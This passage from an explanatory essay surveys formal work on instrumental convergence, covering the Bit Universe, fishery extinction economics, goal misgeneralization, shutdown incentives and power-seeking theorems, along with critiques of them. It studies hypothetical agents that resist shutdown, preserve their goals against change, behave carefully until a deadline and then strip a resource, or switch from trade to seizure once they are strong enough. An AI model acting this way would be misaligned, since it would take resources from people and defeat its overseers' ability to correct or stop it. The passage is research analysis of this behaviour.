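Theorem 2 also requires the resources to be useful. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. If a compatible cheap lunch supplies what the agent needs for a plan that gets more than u from those regions, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in this region, because a plan without one gets at most u from the others.

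Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference between its utilities for the best and worst states of the region. If the resources would let it gain more than Δ elsewhere, every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in the region. Suppose the agent can get a utility of 10 from the other regions without these resources and 15 with them. If Δ is 3, the gain of 5 is larger, so it will take some. If Δ is 8, the theorem doesn't determine whether it will, because taking them could lower the region's utility by more or less than 5.

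These theorems don't determine how much the agent takes. A plan that removed one unit of energy from a region and left everything else there untouched would satisfy all three.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares add more specific rules to show an agent using up a whole region. In their Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In each region, it can burn at most one bit and change at most one bit per time step. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

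Take two regions of four bits each, with enough time steps for any plan. Region h, where people live, starts as 1111, and region g starts as 0000. Each 1 in g is worth 1 to the agent. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to get its energy from g, so it burns two of the zeros there and turns the other two into 1s. If it burns all of h, it has enough energy to turn all four zeros in g into 1s. The agent's best total utility depends on how much it values each 1 in h:

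| Value of each 1 in h | Leaves h alone | Burns two bits of h | Burns all of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

At a weight of 0, the agent burns all of h and reaches 4. At a weight of 2, it leaves h intact and reaches 10, with 8 from h and 2 from g.

Burning only one bit of h would not help, because the agent needs two more units of energy for each additional 1 in g and would still get only two 1s. An agent that considered one unit at a time would therefore stop too soon, like an agent that needs 40 more coins and turns down the first because it is useless alone. The rule about the next unit has to cover however many units the agent needs to make a difference.

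Two bits of h bring one more 1 in g, so the agent leaves h alone whenever h's weight is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. The energy from h raises what the agent can get from g by 2, and the states of h differ in value by at most four times h's weight, so the gain in g is larger than any loss in h whenever that weight is below 0.5.

An agent does not always take resources first from the region it values least. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that wants to turn a 0 into a 1 in its most valued region. It can get the energy by burning either a 1 in its least valued region or a 0 in a region of middling value. It should burn the 0, because the 1 adds to its score and the 0 currently adds nothing.

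A high weight does not guarantee that the agent will leave a region alone, either. Suppose h starts as 0000 and keeps its weight of 2. The agent's best plan is to burn all of g and turn every bit in h into a 1, for a utility of 8. If the people in h wanted zeros, the agent has overwritten everything they wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, with any positive weight on h, an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there, because if two remained, the agent could burn one and turn the other into a 1.

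In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a large one. The agent would then tend to move resources into that region. Thorstad is right that nothing in the theorems makes a low weight likely. But a large weight on 1s protects people only if people want 1s, so the designers also have to get the agent's utility function for the region right. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this to be hard because human preferences are complicated, and Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems don't support that claim.

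Thorstad also finds the results unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would partly agree, since they expect the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The more serious gap is in how much an agent would take. Thorstad notes that most agents should sometimes move resources from one place to another, but that a threat to humanity's future requires them to take enough to disempower people permanently. The Bit Universe agent can go that far because it loses only the bit when it burns one.

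A saturating target changes the result. Suppose the agent is indifferent to h and needs only two 1s in g. It can get these without h, so Theorem 2 no longer applies, although by Theorem 1 burning h is still among its best plans. Now suppose that each attempt to turn a 0 into a 1 has a 10% chance of failing and uses up the energy either way. Without h, the agent has energy for only two attempts, and both must work, so its chance of success is 0.81. With four more units of energy from h, it can try again after a failure, which raises its chance above 0.99 and gives it a reason to burn h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model contains no chance events, so this reason doesn't arise there.

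### Trade, force and abundance

The AI writers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had earlier suggested that powerful machines would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for most goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while it gains more that way than by taking the resources by force or other means. They think trade could well be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

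Suppose the coin agent can earn 20 coins by trading with the owner of some machines. It can instead try to seize the machines, gaining 50 coins if it succeeds and losing 40 if it fails. With a 50 per cent chance of success, seizing them has an expected gain of 5 coins, so the agent should trade. With a 90 per cent chance, the expected gain is 41 coins, so it should try to seize them. The two options have the same expected gain when the chance of success is two in three. An agent that has traded honestly for years could therefore start seizing resources once it becomes stronger, even though its goal hasn't changed.

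Tipler's argument from abundance fails in the model because taking resources from one region doesn't stop the agent from taking them from another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that space may offer far more energy than Earth. But they point out that each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that plants and other biomass hold around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre, averaged over all land. An agent with no preference about what happens to people would leave that energy alone only if collecting it used more resources than it provided.

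This conclusion is easier to reach in the model than in practice, because the model's agent acts in every region at every time step, so work on Earth never delays work in the asteroid belt. A real agent with only one spacecraft, or one year, might have to choose between them, and would then have a reason to leave the poorer site alone.

### What the model leaves out

Tarsney argues that results based on such specific rules for regions and resources can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that most later theorems build on a different model.

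Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. In their model, nothing the agent does in one region can harm another, except by using up resources. If burning h also polluted g, the agent would have to subtract that damage from what it gained. They also say they can represent other agents only by assuming that the agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in a region, whoever is there. This leaves out much of what makes trade difficult, such as a partner that prepares for an attack because it expects one.

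They also assume that the agent can find the best plan however much calculation this takes, which would require it to be nearly omniscient. Real systems have to approximate, and the model can't show when such a system would discover that it could strip a region of its resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a sufficiently powerful system would probably strip the region if it could work out how. They add that limited agents might have further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power, which is of no use to an agent that can already calculate anything.

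Finally, the agent is not part of its environment, so nothing in the regions can damage it or switch it off, and the basic model gives it no reason to protect itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest adding a rule that the agent loses all its effective actions if certain regions enter certain states, which would represent its death. To represent computing power, they suggest letting it act only once every hundred steps until it acquires a particular resource. They consider both fixes ad hoc and would prefer a model in which the agent is part of the world it acts on.

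## When does an agent use up, neglect or give up what it depends on?

An agent can depend on something completely and still have a reason to use it up. Suppose the coin agent's only power source is a diesel generator. Diesel is useful to it only as fuel, like the bits that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent burns for energy. The agent should make the tank last until 31 December, but any diesel left in January adds nothing to its score.

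The network is infrastructure, so recording one transfer leaves the computers in place for the next. But the computers wear out, and the agent can have a reason to let them. If a machine will fail in February unless someone repairs it in November, the coin agent shouldn't pay for the repair, because February is after its deadline.

An agent can harvest a forest or a fish stock every year only if it leaves enough to grow back. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) examines when harvesting a species to extinction is the best choice for an owner who cares only about profit.

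### Growth against the discount rate

Suppose an agent owns 100 tonnes of fish that grow by 5 per cent a year. It can catch them at no cost and sell any amount at one coin a tonne. If it sells them all now, it gets 100 coins. If it sells only the growth, it gets 5 coins a year for ever. At a discount rate of δ, those payments are worth

5/(1 + δ) + 5/(1 + δ)² + 5/(1 + δ)³ + … = 5/δ

At 3 per cent, this comes to about 167 coins, so the agent does better by keeping the stock. At 10 per cent, it comes to 50, so the agent should sell every fish. The two plans are equally good at 5 per cent, which is the stock's growth rate.

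The same threshold applies to a single tonne. If the agent leaves it in the water for a year, it becomes 1.05 tonnes, worth 1.05/(1 + δ) coins today. That is more than one coin only if δ is below 5 per cent. Any other income the agent has does not affect the calculation.

An agent can use up a resource without being impatient. If it can invest its coins at 10 per cent, a tonne of fish growing at 5 per cent is a poor investment. The University of Houston's *Economics of Environment* gives the example of a company that, if it had caught every blue whale in 1960, would now earn more in interest than it could by whaling. The example assumes that buyers would have paid a good price for all those whales at once.

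Many stocks grow faster, in percentage terms, when they are smaller. Clark (2013), in *Mathematics and Resource Management*, gives a common formula for yearly growth:

G(x) = r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the size of the stock, K is the size at which it stops growing, and r is its growth rate when it is very small. If K is 200 tonnes and r is 10 per cent a year, a stock of 100 tonnes grows by 5 tonnes a year. But the hundredth tonne adds almost nothing to that growth, so even an agent with a low discount rate gains by selling it. The agent should keep a tonne only if the growth it adds each year, as a percentage of that tonne, is higher than the discount rate.

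At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the agent should keep 30 tonnes. Selling 70 tonnes now and about 2.55 a year afterwards is worth about 106 coins, compared with 100 for selling everything now. The agent should sell the whole stock only if the rate is 10 per cent or more. This is why *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) states the condition for extinction in terms of a species' maximum growth rate.

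Clark's result assumes that profit rises in proportion to the catch. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser drop this assumption in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* and find that when the discount rate is above the growth rate, extinction is the best plan only if the stock starts small. Suppose a stock grows at 5 per cent a year and an agent has no use for more than 4 tonnes a year. A stock of 100 tonnes grows by 5 tonnes a year, which is more than the agent takes, so it survives at any discount rate. A stock of 40 tonnes grows by only 2 tonnes in the first year, and at a discount rate of 10 per cent the agent should take 4 tonnes a year until none remain.

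A small stock can be at risk even when the discount rate is low. Some species die out once their numbers fall below a minimum, and Cropper shows that extinction can be the most profitable plan for a stock just above it. This can be true even if catching the last animals is unprofitable, as long as it is profitable to catch enough to take the stock below the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 20 tonnes, the part above 20 grows by 5 per cent a year, the stock can't exceed 70, and each tonne sells for one coin. A stock of 21 tonnes would take about 80 years to reach 70. The agent could then sell about 2.4 tonnes a year, but at a discount rate of 3 per cent that income is worth only about 8 coins today. Selling all 21 tonnes now brings 21 coins.

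### Costs, prices and ownership

Fish usually cost more to catch as they become scarce. Clark explains this with a model by the economist H. S. Gordon, in which a day's fishing catches a fixed fraction q of the stock x. If a tonne sells for p and a day's fishing costs c, the day's profit is p × q × x − c. Fishing stops paying when the stock falls to

x = c/(p × q)

If a day's fishing catches 1 per cent of the stock and costs 0.2 coins, and a tonne sells for one coin, fishing is profitable only while the stock is above 20 tonnes. However high its discount rate, the agent has no reason to fish the stock below that level. But if better equipment lets the agent catch 2 per cent of the stock in a day at the same cost, fishing remains profitable until the stock falls to 10 tonnes. An agent that becomes more capable can therefore start to use up what it previously left alone.

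Clark's case for extinction also requires the price to exceed the cost of catching a unit even as the stock approaches zero, a condition Sinn (1982) emphasises in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*. An earlier model by V. L. Smith made extinction the best plan for species that grow slowly enough, apparently without this condition. Sinn traces that result to Smith's assumption that each extra fisherman lowers the catch of the others, even when the number of fish is the same. Under that assumption, a small enough crew can always profit from whatever fish remain. When Sinn lets each fisherman's catch depend only on the number of fish, as Gordon did, extinction is never the best plan.

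Sinn points out two exceptions. Animals that gather in large groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy, can be easy to catch down to the last shoal. A species can also die out without anyone catching the last of it. If fishing stays profitable until only 20 tonnes are left, but the stock can't recover from below 30, rising costs will not save it. Berck (1979) concludes in *Open Access and Extinction* that, in fisheries anyone can enter, extinction depends entirely on which of these two levels is higher.

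As fish become scarcer, higher prices can cancel the effect of the higher cost of catching them. If the price doubles every time the stock halves, a day's catch always sells for the same amount, so fishing that is profitable with a stock of 40 tonnes is still profitable with a stock of one. But an agent that owns the stock and expects the price to rise over time also has a reason to wait. Suppose the stock grows by 5 per cent a year, the price rises by 6 per cent, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A tonne that would sell for one coin now will sell for about 1.113 coins if left for a year. Those coins have a present value of about 1.012, so the agent should leave the tonne in the water.

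*On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) describes how demand can change the outcome for a species. In the nineteenth-century United States, a new way of tanning created a market for raw buffalo hides, and the buffalo population collapsed. Substitutes don't necessarily protect a group of species. In one version of the paper's model, buyers turn to the remaining species as others become scarce, and the slowest-growing species disappear first. The total catch can stay high in the meantime, which hides the losses.

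The owners in these examples keep whatever they leave in the water. If 100 agents share the stock and each is equally likely to catch any given fish, an agent that leaves one tonne can expect to get back only about 0.01 tonnes the following year. It should take the tonne now even if it doesn't discount the future. Researchers have given groups of language models a similar shared stock to harvest.

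Whaling in the eastern Arctic shows how much ownership can matter. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay studied the early Dutch whaling industry and found that rules designed only to maximise its profits could have saved the region's bowhead whales and raised the whalers' incomes. The whales' extinction there was therefore not the result of an owner following Clark's arithmetic.

### A fixed end date

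A deadline can have the same effect as a high discount rate, but later. Suppose an agent's score is the number of tonnes it sells over ten years, with no discounting, and the lake can hold only 100 tonnes. The agent scores highest by selling the 5 tonnes of growth each year and then the remaining 100 tonnes at the end of the tenth year, for a total of 150. Selling everything at the start would give it only 100, and selling only the growth would give it 50.

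Until the final harvest, this agent catches the same amount as an agent that will keep the stock forever, so years of careful harvesting are weak evidence about what it will do at the deadline. If the lake had room for more fish, the agent's best plan would be to catch nothing for ten years and then sell about 163 tonnes, which would make it look even more careful before the deadline.

An agent that doesn't know when it will have to stop may sell its stock early. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off each year, and only fish it has already sold count towards its score. A tonne it leaves for a year becomes 1.05 tonnes, but the agent has only a 90 per cent chance of being there to sell them. The expected amount is 0.945 tonnes, so it should sell everything now. With the same ten-year deadline but no risk of being switched off, it would have kept the stock until the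 end.

### An agent that cut down its own trees

In the fishing examples, the agent uses up the stock because that gives it the highest score. A learning agent can also destroy its own supply even when this lowers its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent placed in a grid of 100 squares with ten trees. The agent received a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down. New trees appeared more often when more trees were standing. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree was about 29 per cent with nine trees, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none.

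The agent learned as it went along, in 256 copies of the grid that the researchers never reset. At first it acted at random and rarely chopped anything. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping. But it kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained, and it cleared most of the grids. It then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and its reward recovered. By the end, it rarely chopped unless there were at least seven trees.

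In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the chance of a new tree appearing on an empty grid to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and this time it could never recover.

The agent did better under the same training reward once it left some trees standing, so the reward didn't make clearing the grid a good plan. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to the goal the agent learned. Until trees became scarce, chopping faster had always brought more reward, so the agent's experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" equally well. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct.

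The goal is identified from the agent's behaviour, with no claim that the agent contains a representation of it. Ignorance could also explain the behaviour, because the agent had not yet learned what happens when the trees run out. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, but under either one an agent can destroy something that its reward gives it good reason to keep.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions the tree-chopping agent but objects that many such examples depend on very simple systems. Thorstad expects more capable systems with wider training to make fewer of these mistakes. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues supports his point about wider training. Agents could collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Those trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting too many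 shields after the monsters had gone, but those trained on runs of 100 steps did not.

Training an agent in a wider range of situations helps it conserve trees only if those situations include running out of them. If the trees don't grow back, an agent that learns purely by trial and error can learn the effects of running out from a real forest only by destroying it. Otherwise, it would need a simulated forest or enough understanding to work out the consequences in advance.

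### Rewards and the agent's own survival

An agent may also achieve its goal better by shutting itself down. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it would win no more games once unplugged. If it instead lost a point for each defeat and gained nothing for a win, it could avoid all future defeats by unplugging itself.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for idealised agents. The best known is AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents as a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, a calculation that no computer could carry out in full.

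At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Martin and colleagues define death as receiving neither. The agent chooses each action based on what it has received so far, so if nothing arrives, it can't act again. In their model, the probabilities of all the observation and reward pairs the agent might receive next can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death. For example, if only two pairs are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying.

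A dead agent receives no further rewards, so its future rewards add up to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step, without anyone having to program this value into it. Death lowers the agent's total reward if the rewards it would otherwise receive add up to more than 0, and raises it if they add up to less.

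Suppose an agent can stop now or run for ten more steps with a reward of −1 at each. Running gives it −10 and stopping gives it 0, so it should stop. If its designers add 2 to the reward at every step, running gives it 10 and stopping still gives it 0, so it should keep running.

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every option lasts for the same number of steps and gains the same total. Here, running gains 20 and stopping gains nothing. The designers could avoid the reversal by treating death as a state with its own reward and adding 2 to that at each step too. Stopping would then be worth 20 over the ten steps and running only 10, so the agent would still stop.

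Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action offers a positive total reward. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. An agent with both positive and negative rewards has to add them up. If it expects six steps at +1 followed by four at −1, it should run for six steps and then stop.

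Designers could create this incentive by accident if they subtract a point for every step to make an agent finish a task quickly. The agent might find that breaking its own machine ends the subtractions sooner than finishing the task would. The coin agent would not benefit in the same way, because the coins it already has still count if it stops.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the choice of rewards could help make agents that shut themselves down, though they warn that an agent seeking its own destruction would be dangerous too. They also caution that real agents may behave differently from their idealised ones. For example, a trained system may not have learned to maximise its training reward. If it hasn't, the sign of that reward does not determine whether the system will try to survive.

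Even an agent with positive rewards may neglect its own protection, because it can learn only from surviving. Suppose it initially thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent risk of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it thinks there is only about an 11 per cent chance that the environment is dangerous, so it estimates its risk of dying at the next step at about 1.1 per cent. If 100 coins depend on its surviving that step, it should pay only about one coin to remove the risk, even though the protection is worth 10 coins if the environment is dangerous.

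Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, given the actions it takes, eventually falls towards zero. The estimate can remain high for other actions. If AIXI has always stayed away from a cliff, for example, its survival is no evidence of what would happen if it jumped.

Evidence about similar machines could make a real agent slower to conclude that it is safe. If an unsafe agent has a 10 per cent risk of failure at each step, surviving 20 steps makes the odds that it is safe only about eight times higher. An agent that started with odds of one in a million, because other machines had failed, would still have good reason to protect itself.

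## Do most possible goals favour keeping and gaining resources?

An agent can shut down now, or it can stay on and later choose between two outcomes, such as holding coins and holding dollars. An observer doesn't know how much the agent values each of these three outcomes, and has no reason to think that any one of them is more likely than the others to be its favourite. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possibilities:

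| Shut down | Coins | Dollars | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six orderings, because two of the three outcomes require it. With n later outcomes instead of two, the share of orderings that favour staying on is n/(n + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine later outcomes. The sizes of the rewards don't matter as long as they differ.

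Most goals may not favour staying on if doing so reduces the agent's reward. Suppose each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If staying on reduces the reward by 0.1, it is best for about 57 per cent of goals. If it reduces the reward by 0.2, the share falls to about 47 per cent, and most goals favour shutting down.

Several researchers have proved general versions of this counting result, which writers on AI call power-seeking theorems. These theorems make Bostrom's phrase "wide range of final goals" more precise.

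### The theorem for optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a common model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the probability of each next state. Every state has a reward. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount factor γ for each step of delay, so a discount rate of 25 per cent a step gives a γ of 1/1.25, or 0.8.

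A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. The theorem covers only agents that follow optimal policies. For a trained system, the reward function in the theorem therefore corresponds to the learned goal, not the training reward.

In one of their examples, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two spots, and the agent can't leave a room once it enters. In the right room, it can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay at only one spot and has to return there each time it visits the other.

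Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, and V(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

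If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. Either spot on the right has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. The spot on the left where the agent can stay has a POWER of about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can collect the other spot's reward only every second step.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only possible reward function rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore count goals in a way that doesn't depend on that choice. They take any reward function and list all the functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states, as in the table above. They say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every such list, at least as many functions favour the first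 as favour the second. This definition allows ties, but they also give a condition under which the reverse statement is false.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If going left is better than going right under some reward function, then exchanging the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right better. Two different functions never turn into the same one, so going right must be better under at least as many functions in the list as going left.

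This requires the right-hand side to contain a copy of everything the agent can do on the left, and the agent to have no other way of reaching either side. If both conditions hold, the result is true at any discount rate. But an exact copy is a strict requirement. The swap would fail if a door on the right jammed one time in a hundred and no door on the left did.

A second theorem is easier to apply, but covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, so only the states they eventually settle into matter. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead stay permanently in either of two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who avoids a ghost can reach thousands of different long-run outcomes, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even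 though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The horizon matters here, as it did for the coin agent. An agent that counts only the reward of the next state gains nothing from the choices it could make later, so if all rewards come independently from the same distribution, it is as likely to go left as right.

Sometimes only a minority of goals favour the action that leads to more POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. From the first state, the agent can reach every outcome available from the second, plus one more. But moving to the first state is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions. For the rest, the agent can reach its favourite outcome more directly through the second state.

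### Agents that learn

Optimal policies can be far beyond what a real agent can find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest measuring an agent's power by the policies it actually knows. Suppose one position leads to two outcomes the agent can find, and another leads to three, two of which it will almost certainly never discover. The first position gives it more power in practice, although the second has the higher POWER.

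*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, which can apply to any process that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. Suppose that every setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged in n ways that lead to survival, and that no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to shutdown. In the table, n is 2, because swapping the 10 with either of the other rewards makes the agent stay on.

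The process doesn't have to be intelligent. In one of the paper's examples, the process has a setting from 1 to 6, in whole numbers, and chooses death only if the setting is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A process that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. DQN, an early algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with neural networks, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms doesn't affect where it goes. A better algorithm might learn to reach a sword three rooms away. If it stays in the first room because a key there has a higher reward, swapping the rewards of the key and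 the sword will make it leave.

Which action most reward functions favour depends on what the rewards are for. At the start of the game, the player has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If each action has its own reward, most reward functions favour one of the other four. If the rewards are instead for later outcomes, and the player will die unless it climbs down, most reward functions favour climbing down because it keeps those outcomes available.

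Turner and Tadepalli say their results are no cause for concern if the agent's goals match people's interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable. They are also less worried about an agent that is retargetable only in its choice of actions. In a footnote, they cite Turner's argument that training with rewards need not make an agent care about reward. To apply the theorem to advanced trained agents, they have to assume that different reward functions would produce agents with different internal goals, and they call this speculation.

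In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. They consider all the goals for which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was optimal both for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

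Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Its training never involved any of the states it can reach from there, so swapping those states' rewards keeps the goal consistent with training. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each list of permutations lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent.

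A state counts towards n only if the agent's expected number of discounted visits to it is above 1. The threshold is 1 because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. Suppose a state takes ten steps to reach and the agent can then stay there. At a discount rate of 25 per cent a step, the discounted visits add up to about 0.67, so the state doesn't count. At 10 per cent, they add up to about 4.7, so it does.

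The result also requires that no reward is negative, because an agent with only negative rewards can do better by shutting down, as in Martin and colleagues' model.

Krakovna and Kramar's most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. The CoinRun agent instead kept doing in the new levels what had worked in the old ones. If trained agents usually carry over familiar goals, how they respond to shutdown will depend on those goals, and counting permutations could give a poor estimate.

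### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad doubts that permutations help much in predicting behaviour. In the two-room example, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, each spot on the left at 2 and each spot on the right at 1. This agent shuts down. It would go right if its values for shutdown and one right-hand spot were swapped, but it acts on the values it has.

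The count could still be useful to someone who doesn't know the agent's values. Thorstad replies that it is useful only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values, which its designers presumably tried to prevent. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some permutations may be more likely than others, but they add that the harmful ones may still be hard to avoid.

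Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers Thorstad. Even if designers choose a good training reward and the agent behaves perfectly in training, its goal may assign any rewards to situations it has not met. However, designers can include some of those situations in training, such as requests to shut down, and the theorem would then no longer apply to them.

Thorstad makes a related point with the example of someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values would favour an option other than helping, but nobody would conclude that a person with even moderately good morals is likely to harm her. The example is convincing for agents known to have decent values, but for an agent whose values are unknown, it shows only that the number of bad options is weak evidence about what the agent will do.

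His most damaging objection concerns how the states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so the danger would be easy to fix. But if the agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

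The opening example has the same problem. If shutdown is split into three outcomes, one for each of three sheep the agent might count, staying on is best for two-fifths of goals instead of two-thirds. An agent is plausibly more likely to care whether it has coins or dollars than which sheep it counts, but that is a claim about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without one. Thorstad is therefore right that counting goals can't by itself establish how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown.

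Thorstad also thinks the model is too simple for the agents people worry about. A superintelligence could presumably reason about whether it ought to shut down, instead of only attaching a reward to each state. This objection is weaker against Turner and Tadepalli, whose results apply to any agent that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, however much moral reasoning went into its utilities.

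None of these theorems proves that agents will gather resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to do so, at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that keeping options open need not involve taking anything from people, and that an agent could want to keep them open without wanting this enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Random desires

There are infinitely many possible goals, so nobody can simply count how many favour each action. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by counting within finite lists of permutations, while Gallow uses probabilities.

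He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires give a number to each way the world could be. He picks these desires at random and asks what she would do in a given decision. If she has n options, he looks for any that she has more than a 1/n chance of choosing. He finds three biases.

First, Sia tends to leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D. If each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is best about 29 per cent of the time, and A and B are each best about 35 per cent of the time. The coin toss is best less often because its expected value is the average of two values, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single value.

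Sia also tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected. Suppose she will later choose between two outcomes. If she keeps her present desires, she will get the one she now prefers. If she lets someone replace them with random ones, she is equally likely to get either. Even if a replacement would also lead to a different pair of outcomes, with their own random values, she should keep her desires about 71 per cent of the time. There are exceptions, such as Gallow's example of an agent that wants to press a button as often as possible, when pressing it changes what the agent wants. The agent has to accept the change to get what it wants now.

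The third bias is towards actions that give her more choices later, as in the opening example. Gallow says this differs from a bias towards survival, resources or power, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. Having more choices can be a disadvantage, because deciding takes longer and others can become resentful.

As Thorstad reports, Gallow distinguishes between keeping options open and maximising the chance that they stay open. Suppose an agent, Sia, has a 90 per cent chance of staying on and choosing between two outcomes, and a backup power supply would raise this to 99 per cent. If she doesn't care about the supply itself, she should want it whenever she prefers at least one of the outcomes to being off, as she does under two-thirds of random desires. But if every outcome has separate random values with and without the supply, she should want it under only about 53 per cent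 of random desires. The bias towards protection almost disappears because her desires about the supply itself matter more than the small improvement in her chances.

Gallow finds no general bias towards gaining resources. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could gain resources at little cost, but he replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so their point already assumes something about the agent's desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that taking power from people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

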